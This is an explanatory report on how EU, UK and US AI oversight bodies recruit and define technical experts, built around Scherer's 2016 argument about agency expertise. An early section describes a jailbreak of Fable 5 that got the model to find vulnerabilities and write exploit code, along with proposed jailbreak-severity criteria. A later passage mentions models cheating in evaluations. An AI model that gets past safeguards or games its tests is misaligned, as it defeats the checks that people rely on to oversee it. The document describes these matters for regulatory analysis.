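# Staffing AI oversight: how regulators find technical experts in a field that spans many disciplines and keeps changing

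## What an agency needs AI experts for, and why they were expected to be hard to find

For a government agency, AI expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to judge what an artificial intelligence system can do and what harm it may cause. A more exact definition is disputed. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States now all have public bodies whose work depends on hiring such experts, in a field that draws on many disciplines and keeps changing.

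Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until it performs well on examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer. A language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from large amounts of text. The larger ones can write, translate, program and answer questions, so EU law treats them as general-purpose AI models. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A model acts as an agent when it uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. Even a model's developers cannot reliably predict what it will do from its internal numbers, so they and governments rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

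### A decision in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one frontier model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and released Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models.

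The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a partner of Anthropic and an investor in it, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Whether that was dangerous is a technical question, and most of the people outside government best placed to answer it thought it was not. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, found that the technique amounted to three words, "Fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she added that the researchers had asked the questions any ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic then gave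 other models the same tasks. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The company had an obvious interest in the answer and had picked its own reviewer, but the government offered little to counter its tests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Lutnick's letter gave no specifics of the security concern.

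The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has the legal power to restrict exports, but it lacked its own AI experts and relied on those elsewhere in the department. When members of Congress asked the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, whether it had done its own analysis, he answered that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, handled assessments. S&P Global (2026), which covered the hearing, also reported that the decision had not gone through interagency review.

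It is hard to establish what those experts concluded. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had found Anthropic's first fixes not good enough and had pushed for more. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and each comes from a party to the dispute. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

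Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, afterwards proposed to score one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could get hold of the technique

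Scoring the first requires someone who has run the same test on many models, and the third requires someone who knows how real attacks are put together. None of the four addresses Lutnick's stated worry about foreign military intelligence, which is a matter for intelligence analysts. To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Judging whether that is a good trade requires statistical knowledge, so one narrow flaw in one product called for at least four kinds of knowledge.

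The same question came up again within two weeks, this time before a launch, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no American AI company had received such a request before. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, described the underlying problem as the United States' lack of a trusted, standardised process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models.

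### The work that needs technical staff

Deciding on a release is the most visible use of AI expertise, but an agency needs it for more routine work too.

An agency needs AI experts to write rules. Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the NSA sets a classified threshold for a model's hacking ability and decides which models cross it. Developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. Someone has to choose the tests and the cut-off, and a poor choice lets dangerous models through or holds up harmless ones. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same office sets the standard and applies it, which leaves no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch its errors.

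Testing models takes different skills from writing rules. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly, and telling these apart takes practice with models. Agencies also receive much of their evidence in documents from companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. An official reading these documents has to notice tests the company left out. After an incident, an investigator has to determine whether it was caused by the model, its safeguards or the way a customer used it.

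Finally, an agency may have to defend its decision in court, where technical details can settle a legal point. Reuters reported that export control specialists doubted Lutnick had the authority to issue his order, because customers use AI models remotely and the export regulations do not cover remote access. A government lawyer answering that argument would want a colleague who could explain exactly what passes between a customer and a model.

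### Which bodies can compel a company

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the clearest case of a body that handles both testing and enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, call for a model's withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with an informal technical discussion with the company, which also requires officials with enough expertise to take part.

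The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models but has no regulatory powers. It and other bodies spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, with the company's cooperation.

CAISI, the American centre in the June case, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It also tests but does not regulate, although, as Anthropic found out, another part of the same department can act on its results. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) calls it the US government's deepest repository of AI expertise, of a kind that most other agencies "sorely lack". In November 2026 an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described it as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader. Its officials had by then been asked to report informally to a White House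 office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Sector regulators are agencies responsible for one industry or one type of harm, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medicines. They can usually compel companies, but only within their own field. They encounter AI as a component of something else, such as a diagnostic tool, a driving system or a sales practice. Their staff know the field well but may not understand the AI.

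### Scherer's argument

In 2016, ten years before the Fable order and before any of the three specialised bodies existed, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer explained why such bodies might struggle to find the right people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* compared legislatures, agencies and courts as possible regulators of AI. Scherer favoured having an agency work out the detailed rules, and most of his reasons concerned expertise.

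Legislators and judges are generalists, but an agency can hire people who already know an industry and help them learn more by giving them a single mission. Scherer quotes James Landis, a former dean of Harvard Law School and a leading defender of agencies, who wrote in 1938 that expertness comes only from working on one problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year". On this view, an agency develops expertise as well as hiring experts. The idea suits railways or electricity, where what an official learned last year still holds this year.

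Scherer then argues that the advantage may shrink when the technology is new, because the only people able to assess its risks may be the researchers developing it. These researchers are few, and companies pay a premium for their knowledge, so they are least likely to join an agency when it needs them most.

Scherer noted that the dominant approaches to AI had changed repeatedly over six decades, and that most researchers in 2016 thought human-level AI would take fundamentally new ideas, which could come from anywhere. The field already drew on computer science, linguistics, probability, mathematics, economics, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy. He thought it almost certain that the relative importance of these would shift as systems became more sophisticated, "possibly quite dramatically". His central worry was therefore that experts on today's AI may struggle to assess the risks of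 future AI.

An agency would also have trouble deciding who counts as an expert. Scherer asks whether a computer scientist with no AI training would qualify, and whether long experience with computer vision (the analysis of images) would equip someone to assess a system that processes language.

The last step concerns the agency itself, which loses most of its flexibility once its founding law passes. Legislators can give a new agency almost any shape, but they fear that it will expand its mission, so they write its leadership structure and rulemaking procedures into that law. The legal scholar John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, on a draft of the article, added that agencies become inflexible for sociological reasons as well as legal ones. He also doubted the certification scheme central to Scherer's proposal, which would limit the liability of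 developers whose systems an agency had certified as safe. If AI systems can act in ways that their designers did not foresee, the agency's staff are also poorly placed to certify them, and better hiring would not fully answer that objection.

Scherer wrote that the problems with expertise are "neither insurmountable nor unique to administrative agencies", since every employer has to weigh one combination of education and experience against another. He claimed only that an agency "may struggle" to keep the right mix of professionals. He had no AI agency to observe, so he reasoned from the history of the field and from general features of agencies.

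### Four claims to test

There are now such agencies, so evidence can bear on the argument. It contains four claims that are easy to run together.

| Claim | What Scherer expected | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth | Judging AI takes people from many disciplines | Agencies judge systems well with staff from one or two |
| Change | The disciplines that matter shift, and expertise dates | People hired for one generation of systems judge the next ones accurately |
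| Scarcity | Those who know most work for developers, who outbid the state | Agencies fill expert posts and keep the people, or get the same knowledge from outside |
| Rigidity | An agency cannot easily reshape itself once its founding law has passed | Agencies alter their staff, structure or powers in time to matter |

Scarcity, breadth and change call for different remedies. Higher pay helps with scarcity but does very little about change, because an agency that outbids every company for this year's best researchers may need different ones in three years. If the field were broad but didn't change, an agency would only have to solve the problem of breadth once.

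Scherer's eight disciplines are the ones AI researchers take ideas from, but an agency has to judge harms, which requires a different set. Security mattered most in June 2026, but it appears among the eight only as a branch of computer science. Biology is not among them, although Leicht and Phillips-Robins put biological threats first among the dangers they expect next.

The Fable case offers mixed evidence on whether experts are scarce. Amazon's researchers found the flaw and an independent consultant assessed it, so the developer was not the only one with the relevant knowledge. But the government first heard of the problem from one large technology company, then worked through it with engineers whom another had sent to Washington. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, an Amazon spokesman said that governments often seek the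 company's advice on security risks. A government that learns of dangers from companies will tend to investigate the ones they choose to report.

So far, rigidity looks like less of a problem than Scherer expected. EU legislators have already postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. In Washington, Lutnick brought in two White House officials to help manage the testing centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But a centre that the executive can rearrange so easily has little protection from political pressure, and providing that protection is one purpose of a founding law.

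## Working out which disciplines the job requires

Scherer's claim that AI oversight requires experts from many disciplines is his easiest to check, because agencies advertise for the people they want. The European and British job adverts from 2026 mostly support it, although the disciplines they list are not the eight he named. But one agency cannot copy another's list, because the disciplines it needs depend on its own legal duties.

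### From duties to questions, and from questions to disciplines

Laws seldom specify which disciplines are needed to enforce them. The EU AI Office, for example, has to judge whether developers have assessed and reduced systemic risks as the AI Act requires. To decide whom to hire for such a task, an agency can list the factual questions its officials would have to answer, the evidence that would settle each one, and the kinds of specialists who know how to produce or criticise that evidence.

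The EU has already written some of the questions. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the AI Act, names four risks that developers must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Finding out whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists as well as AI researchers, because much of the evidence is biological. A virologist or bacteriologist has to judge whether the model's answers are correct and which steps would still require a laboratory and practical skill. Behavioural scientists can test whether the answers help people with little training by comparing those who have the model with those who don't. Machine-learning engineers make sure the test draws out everything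 the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's team for chemical and biological risks has all of these specialists, plus biosecurity experts and policy specialists, according to its summer 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The advertised post is for someone who can tell whether a protein designed by a specialised model would work in an experiment.

**Can the model break into computer systems?** A computer can often check the result, so testing is faster. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* mentions more than 80 automated cyber tests but says such tests often understate what a model can do, so the institute also has cyber and AI experts probe models together. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network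 that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. An agency needs software engineers to build the mock network, security experts to make the attack realistic, and people who know how models behave under test. The institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* gives "models cheating in evaluations" as an example of what the team has to check, and someone who knows only networks might record a cheat as a successful break-in.

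To find out whether a model manipulates users, a regulator has to study what happens to them, because reading the model's output can't settle the question. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, such as talking to different versions of a model, and then compare the groups. *Research Assistant*, the AI Security Institute's advert for a post on its Human Influence team, therefore requires experience with human experiments and advanced statistics, and welcomes psychologists and cognitive scientists. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* draws on the team's studies of nearly 100,000 people. Over time, some participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A single session would not have revealed this change, so the institute also needs people who can keep a study running for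 weeks.

**Will it displace workers?** Tests can show which tasks a model performs, but whether employers then cut jobs depends on wages, prices and demand for what they sell. Answering the question takes labour economists with payroll and survey data. Job loss is not among the Code's four risks. UK AISI's Societal Impacts team studies crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access), and its *Research Engineer* advert lists economics only as one of several desirable specialisms. The institute's research agenda covers AI's effects on "economic and societal structures" only in broad terms. An AI agency can reasonably leave the question to a labour ministry, as long as someone at the ministry knows what the models can do.

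Voters may care more about the last question than about the other three. But an agency creates posts to carry out its legal duties, so it will tend to list expertise in a subject that no law assigns to it as "desirable" rather than required.

### The ten sub-profiles in the EU's 2026 call

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts in its AI Office, to be filled during 2027 if the budget allows. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. It divides the technology specialists into ten sub-profiles. The Commission also welcomes applicants with a mixture of skills.

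To see what each would do, suppose a developer reports that its new model gives hackers no serious help, and an outside researcher complains that it does. The grouping and tasks below come from applying the call's descriptions to this imaginary case.

| Group | Sub-profile | What the person adds to the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How models are built and run | AI and machine learning | Explains how training produced the model's abilities, and whether further training could bring out more |
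| | AI software engineering | Builds the test environment and makes the result repeatable |
| | AI infrastructure | Works out what hardware an attacker would need to run the model |
| How models fail | AI safety | Tries to get past the safeguards and checks the developer's own evaluations |
| | AI security | Judges whether the hacking ability is real, and whether thieves could steal the model |
| Whom they harm | AI risk areas | Judges whether real attackers would gain anything |
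| | AI sociotechnical | Measures the effects on people, with surveys and experiments |
| Whether the company complied | AI audit and compliance | Compares the report with each legal requirement and lists the gaps |
| | Technical project management | Coordinates the specialists and keeps the work on schedule |
| What comes next | Strategic foresight and quantitative analysis | Estimates how soon cheaper models will have the same ability, and how the company will respond to a penalty |

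Only the three sub-profiles in the top group are mainly about building and running AI systems. An agency that hired only excellent model builders could explain much about how the model works, but would struggle to judge whether criminals would want to use it or whether the company had broken the law.

The boundaries between sub-profiles are loose. Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, appears under both safety and security. The security sub-profile also combines protecting a model from theft with assessing how useful it is for hacking, which are rather different jobs.

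Ten is also an undercount. The risk-area sub-profile covers expertise in "one or more of" loss of control, CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, as well as risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. CBRN alone includes chemistry, microbiology and nuclear physics. A virologist and an expert on persuasion would both fit this sub-profile, but neither could do the other's work.

An enforcement body needs forecasting expertise because of the work the Code creates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer's safety framework must include forecasting methods. If a company predicts that its next model will stay below some danger level for a year, an official has to be able to judge whether the forecast is sound or just suits the company.

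### How two other bodies divide the work

National authorities in the EU work from a different list. They supervise most AI systems in high-risk uses, such as education, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. As the European Commission's *Article 70* gives the law's third paragraph, each authority must have enough staff "permanently available" who know these subjects in depth:

- how AI technologies work
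- cybersecurity
- data and computing
- the protection of personal data
- fundamental rights
- risks to health and safety

They must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. Member states have to review these needs every year.

Three of these seven areas (data protection, fundamental rights, and standards and law) are mainly work for lawyers. The list omits experiments on people, computing hardware and forecasting. This is defensible for an authority that spends its time on, say, software for selecting students, but it is a weakness when the software is an agent built on a general-purpose model, because the authority then has to understand the model too.

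The paragraph gives no number of staff and leaves unclear whether each official must understand all seven areas or the staff must cover them collectively. Only the second reading is practical, since very few people have an in-depth understanding of both cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The phrase "permanently available" is stricter, so an authority that kept one lawyer and called in a consultant for technical cases would have trouble arguing that it complied.

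The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) organises its staff mainly by risk. In October 2026 its job board grouped a cyber and autonomous systems team and a chemical and biological team under "Risks", and a red team and an alignment team (which works on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) under "Solutions". It listed Human Influence and Core Technology separately. The board shows only teams that are advertising jobs, so it is not a full list. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert describes another team, Model Transparency, which reviews developers' own risk assessments.

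The Commission sorts technology specialists mostly by skill and brings them together for each case. UK AISI puts virologists and machine-learning engineers in the same permanent team, so they learn each other's methods, but it may have to hire similar engineers for several teams. Permanent teams suit an institute that tests the same few dangers in one model after another. A pool of specialists works better for a regulator, which can't predict what the next complaint will be about. It also makes sense that UK AISI has no audit group, because it has no law to enforce.

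### Economics, neuroscience and philosophy

Scherer's list included several disciplines that shaped AI, some of which now matter to regulators for largely unrelated reasons.

Economics has the firmest place among these disciplines. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists economists among the office's staff, and the 2026 call asks for knowledge of the economics of AI and for "game-theoretic modeling", the mathematical study of how parties act when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. An enforcement team can use this modeling directly. If two developers are racing to release similar models, for example, each may cut its testing short because it expects the other to, and a fine set without accounting for the race may not change what either developer does.

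Most current AI models use neural networks, which neuroscience inspired through a loose analogy with brain cells. Neither the EU call nor the British adverts for the biological, cyber and influence teams mention neuroscience. The AI work closest to neuroscience today is interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. A neuroscientist may well be good at that, but the Commission lists it as a skill of AI safety specialists. UK AISI does want cognitive scientists, mainly to study the people who use AI.

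None of these adverts mentions philosophy either, though some of the work calls for it. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a GovAI report, explains that under the Code a developer must describe the principles it wants its model to follow, how the model should rank them when instructions conflict, and which topics it should refuse. Checking whether those principles contradict each other takes training in careful argument. Manipulation raises a similar problem, because a trial can measure how far a chatbot changed people's opinions but cannot show at what point persuasion becomes wrong. Lawyers are used to dealing with conflicting principles and can do much of this work, so a small agency would probably do better to consult a philosopher a few days a year than to create a post for one.

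### Specialists, generalists and mixed case teams

Specialists catch errors that nobody else would notice. In UK AISI's cyber testing, for example, automated tests alone underestimated what a model could do when an expert used it. But specialists are hard to redeploy. If the work is mostly about biology one year and hacking the next, a virologist cannot switch to the new work.

Generalists can move between topics, and they are often better at deciding which of several problems matters most. UK AISI's chemical and biological team is open to "talented generalists" as well as virologists. But a generalist may sense that a company's report is wrong without being able to say where, and then lose the argument to the company's own scientists.

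Many agencies would like a third type, who is expert in two fields. UK AISI's advert for a biological models researcher requires practical machine learning, computational biology, experimental design and clear writing. Someone with all these skills prevents a lot of misunderstanding, but few such people exist, and an agency that relies on hiring one may leave the post empty for a long time.

The Commission uses mixed case teams. Under the 2026 call, technology specialists and legal officers investigate possible infringements together, sometimes with national authorities. The technology specialists run the tests, and the legal officers work out whether the results amount to a breach. Paralegals keep the file in order, while operations specialists sort incoming messages and track the company's outstanding obligations. The AI Office has had its main enforcement powers only since August 2026,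 so there is little record yet of how well this works.

Members of a team drawn from several disciplines can misread each other's evidence. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 3 of 10 attempts. A security expert takes this as proof that the model can break in. A lawyer may hear "30%" and conclude that it usually fails. A statistician objects that with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and if each attempt has an independent 30% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A case file that records only "3 out of 10" will mislead whoever makes the decision.

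The easiest remedy is to have each specialist write down what the result means for the decision and what would change that view. Both employers recruit for this skill. In its call, the EU asks for people who can put complex technical ideas into clear language, and UK AISI wants researchers who can explain uncertainty "without blurring the bottom line".

The other failure is leaving a risk that no one is responsible for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that two units of the AI Office handle the rules affecting agents, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, and that the exact division between them is unclear. They also note that an agent may cause harm through the combination of the model, the tools it uses and the setting where a customer runs it. Three specialists could each examine one of these, find nothing wrong, and miss the cause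 of the harm.

Early in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged in a job advert that risk models for agents, including the risk of losing control of them, were far less developed than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological threats. It was setting up a new team to close the gap. By October, its job board listed the post of workstream lead for the subject under the alignment team. The institute deserves credit for noticing the gap, but its work on this risk had lagged even though it had been organised around risks from the start. An agency can guard against such gaps by keeping a table of risks with named owners, provided one person is also responsible for any risk that doesn't fit in the table.

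### Twenty posts, or twelve

A new agency would need more than one person in each of the Commission's ten sub-profiles, because people take holidays, fall ill and resign. Some will also have worked for the company under investigation and have to stay out of the case.

Suppose each specialist is away 15% of the time. Twenty-five days of leave in a working year of about 250 already account for 10%. If absences are independent and each of the ten specialisms has one person, the chance that all ten are covered on a given day is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With two people in each, both are away 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so the chance of full cover rises to 0.9775¹⁰, or about 80%. A third person in each would raise it to 97%, at a cost of ten more salaries.

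Not every case needs all ten specialisms, so these figures make having only one expert in each look somewhat worse than it is. Two per specialism is still a sensible minimum, which means 20 posts, not counting lawyers or managers. That is half the number the Commission hopes to recruit in 2027 across all four profiles.

Many agencies will be smaller. An agency of 12 people, for example, might have a head, two lawyers and someone to run operations. That leaves eight technical posts, which it can use in three ways.

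| Use of the eight posts | Specialisms covered | Still covered with one person away | What the agency gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person in each of eight specialisms | 8 | 7 | Two specialisms and all cover for absence |
| Two people in each of four | 4 | 4 | Six specialisms |
| Eight people with two specialisms each | 10 | 9 or 10 | Depth, and probably speed of hiring |

In the last row, eight people with two specialisms each fill 16 places, enough to cover six specialisms twice and four once. This option looks best in the table, but it needs eight of the people who are hardest to find. A more realistic agency would look for people with common pairings, such as machine learning with software engineering, or safety with security, and accept some gaps in coverage.

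The agency could most easily do without specialists in hardware and forecasting, because few individual cases depend on them and outsiders publish on both. Doing without specialists in experiments on people would be a greater loss. The agency could still read a developer's study of manipulation and criticise its statistics, but it could not run its own study if it distrusted the result. It would also have to borrow a virologist for every biological case. Britain can draw on more than one public body for biology. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a separate laboratory, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

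A 12-person agency could instead cover one danger thoroughly, though it may be too small even for that. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, concentrates almost entirely on the risks from AI agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues put its staff at 30.

A team of 12 can cover more of the expertise that a national authority needs under Article 70. The two lawyers can share data protection, fundamental rights, and standards and law. Eight specialists can cover AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, and health and safety, with two people in each field. The authority would then meet the legal list, at least on paper. It would be weakest in health and safety, where the same two people would have to understand medical devices, industrial machinery and whatever else companies put AI into.

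## Defining AI expertise in terms an agency can hire by

An agency may know that it needs two AI safety specialists and still not know who qualifies. Scherer left his two test cases undecided: a computer scientist with no AI training, and a computer-vision specialist faced with a language system. A recruiter has to accept or reject such applicants.

The computer scientist can do part of the job. To test whether a model helps hackers, they can build a mock network and say whether the model's code would run. But they would struggle to explain why a model failed a test, because that takes practice with models.

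The vision specialist's case has become easier since 2016. Vision and language researchers then mostly used different types of neural network. Both now rely largely on the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, and many models handle images and text together. A vision specialist would therefore understand how a language model learns and how a test score can mislead, for instance when the training data contained the test questions. They would know less about how users get a chatbot to bypass its safeguards, or how an agent fails partway through a long task.

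A person can be expert enough for some assessments but not for others. Employers seldom define expertise by the assessments someone can do, because asking for a degree, past work or a list of skills is easier.

### Four kinds of definition

An agency can define an AI expert as someone with a degree or doctorate in computer science or a related subject. This kind of definition is the quickest to apply, and a rejected applicant will find it hard to claim unfair treatment. But an agency that relies on degrees will hire computer scientists with no AI training and people whose doctorates covered methods no longer in use. It will also turn away people who learned on the job. According to CSET's *The U.S. AI Workforce*, nearly 75% of Americans in technical AI occupations had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022, so requiring even a bachelor's degree would rule out about a quarter of them.

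Scott Kupor, director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has campaigned against such requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires* describes his favourite example, Edward Coristine, a 19-year-old college dropout whom Kupor called a "world-class software developer". The example is a good reason not to require a degree for writing software, but it is less helpful to an AI regulator, because someone can write excellent software without being able to tell whether a company's safety tests are sound.

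An agency can look instead at the papers a candidate has published, the models they have trained or the security flaws they have found. This record shows that the person has done real work, and it is usually more recent than a degree. It can still overstate the ability of someone who did a small part of a paper with forty authors, or who is famous for solving one narrow problem. Hiring by record shuts out people who can't show their work, such as company researchers bound by confidentiality and security testers with private clients. It also favours people who build models over people who study the harm models do.

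Job titles are a particularly weak record of experience. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) examined the duties in American job adverts and found that 94% of adverts for machine-learning engineers involved developing AI, compared with 52% for data scientists. A recruiter who sees "data scientist" on a CV can therefore infer almost nothing about whether the applicant has built AI.

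A definition by competency lists the skills that a job requires and accepts anyone who has them, however they learned them. The agency has to say what it wants, and self-taught people get a chance. But this approach can admit people who overstate their skills, or who have every skill on the list but can't combine them into a judgement. It also excludes people whose main skill is too new to be on the list. Labour economists have had a similar problem, because many of them count a job as an AI job if the advert mentions any one of a long list of AI skills. CSET warns that this includes people who use AI tools only incidentally.

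Skill lists also take a long time to write. OPM studied the general skills of federal IT staff in 2021, surveyed more than 24,000 employees and supervisors about 84 technical skills in 2024, and issued the resulting framework in April 2026 (Kupor, 2026, *Federal Workforce Competency Initiative*). Two years between survey and framework may be tolerable for database administration, but a 2024 survey of AI safety skills would have missed much of what testers now do with agents.

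The remaining option is to define an expert as someone who can do a particular assessment task, such as finding the flaw in a developer's report on its own model. This definition is closest to the job, and it settles both of Scherer's cases without an argument about what "expert" means. But an agency that uses it may hire someone who has practised that one task and can do little else. It may also reject a quick learner who would master the task in a month, or a virologist who knows which answers would be dangerous but can't run the model alone. Someone also has to set and mark the test, which is hard for an agency that has no experts yet.

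### The US government's definition

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to identify the key skills for AI jobs and to create or update an official job category (an "occupational series") for AI work. OPM also had to estimate how many federal employees hold AI posts and forecast how many such employees agencies would need in two and five years. Congress allowed 18 months for the skills and the job category. OPM published the skills in July 2023, about a year late. Of the 57 competencies it named, 43 were general ones that would suit many other occupations, such as problem solving, and 14 were technical, such as machine learning and statistics.

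The definition of AI work followed in April 2024. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, describes it as designing and developing systems that use techniques such as machine learning to process data for "intelligent decisions or predictions". A post counts as an AI post if it meets four conditions:

- the work fits the definition
- the person does it regularly
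- it takes up at least 25% of their time
- the agency would require higher-level AI knowledge when hiring for it

The words "designing and developing" are a problem for a regulator, because an official who tests a company's model does not design or develop it. OPM evidently meant to include such officials, since its examples of AI roles include a test and evaluation specialist and a risk and ethics specialist who assesses technical and societal risks. But the guidance also requires every AI post to match the definition, so a strict personnel officer could refuse to classify either role as AI work.

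The 25% threshold produces odd totals. An agency with 40 people who each spend 20% of their time on AI would have the equivalent of eight full-time experts, but officially no AI posts. If another agency had ten people who each spent 30% of their time on AI, it would count ten posts for the equivalent of three full-time experts. None of the ten could have "(AI)" in their job title, because OPM reserves that label for people who do AI work most of the time.

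The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) decided against a new job category for AI work. It had found such work in 29 existing categories, most often IT management, management and program analysis, and data science, and concluded that a single category would limit agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that OPM had not met its duty on AI job categories. GAO still listed the duty as unmet in May 2024, after the guidance came out. By July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations in the 2023 report, not including the one on this duty.

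OPM's decision suits the breadth of the field, because a single category would have had to fit an agricultural engineer who works with drones, a health scientist and a technology lawyer, all of whom are among OPM's examples. But it also means that nobody can find the government's AI experts by looking up one job code.

In April 2026 OPM went further and replaced the qualification standard for IT management posts, the first step in a planned revision of more than 600 job classifications. OPM now sets the general skills and the level required at each grade, and each agency has to define the technical skills itself (Kupor, 2026, *Competency-Based Qualification Standards for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210*). This is sensible for agencies that already have technical staff, but an agency hiring its first AI expert doesn't yet have the expertise it needs to define those skills.

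### How many experts there are

In 2026 CSET changed its definition of the American AI workforce, and its count fell by a factor of more than 50.

The old definition came from *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021). Gehlhaus and Mutis wanted to know how many people worked on AI products or could do so with minor training, so they counted everyone in 54 occupations, including marketing and procurement. The new definition covers only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. A job that clearly does so counts whether or not it requires AI skills, so project managers on development teams are included. If the contribution is doubtful, the job counts only if it definitely requires AI skills.

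Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) collected every federal job advert from January 2016 to March 2026 in the seven job series where AI staff are most likely to work. It used keywords to pick out the technical adverts, then searched those for explicit mentions of AI.

| Who counts | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US workers** | | |
| Everyone in 54 occupations, 2018 | 14 million | Gehlhaus and Mutis |
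| Only the technical occupations among them, 2018 | 7.8 million | Gehlhaus and Mutis |
| CSET's old definition, applied to 2026 data | Nearly 28 million | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| People who help to develop AI systems, 2026 | 519,000 | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| **Federal job adverts, 2016–2026** | | |
| Seven job series likely to include AI staff | Over 165,000 | Brookings |
| Technical jobs within those series | Over 56,000 | Brookings |
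| Technical jobs that mention AI | About 1,600 | Brookings |

Part of the rise from 14 million to 28 million probably comes from a change of data source rather than growth, because the 2018 figure is from a Census Bureau survey and the 2026 figure is from a commercial database of online profiles. The 519,000 is also an estimate, which assumes that if half the adverts for an occupation involve developing AI, so do half the existing jobs. Nobody has tested that assumption directly for AI.

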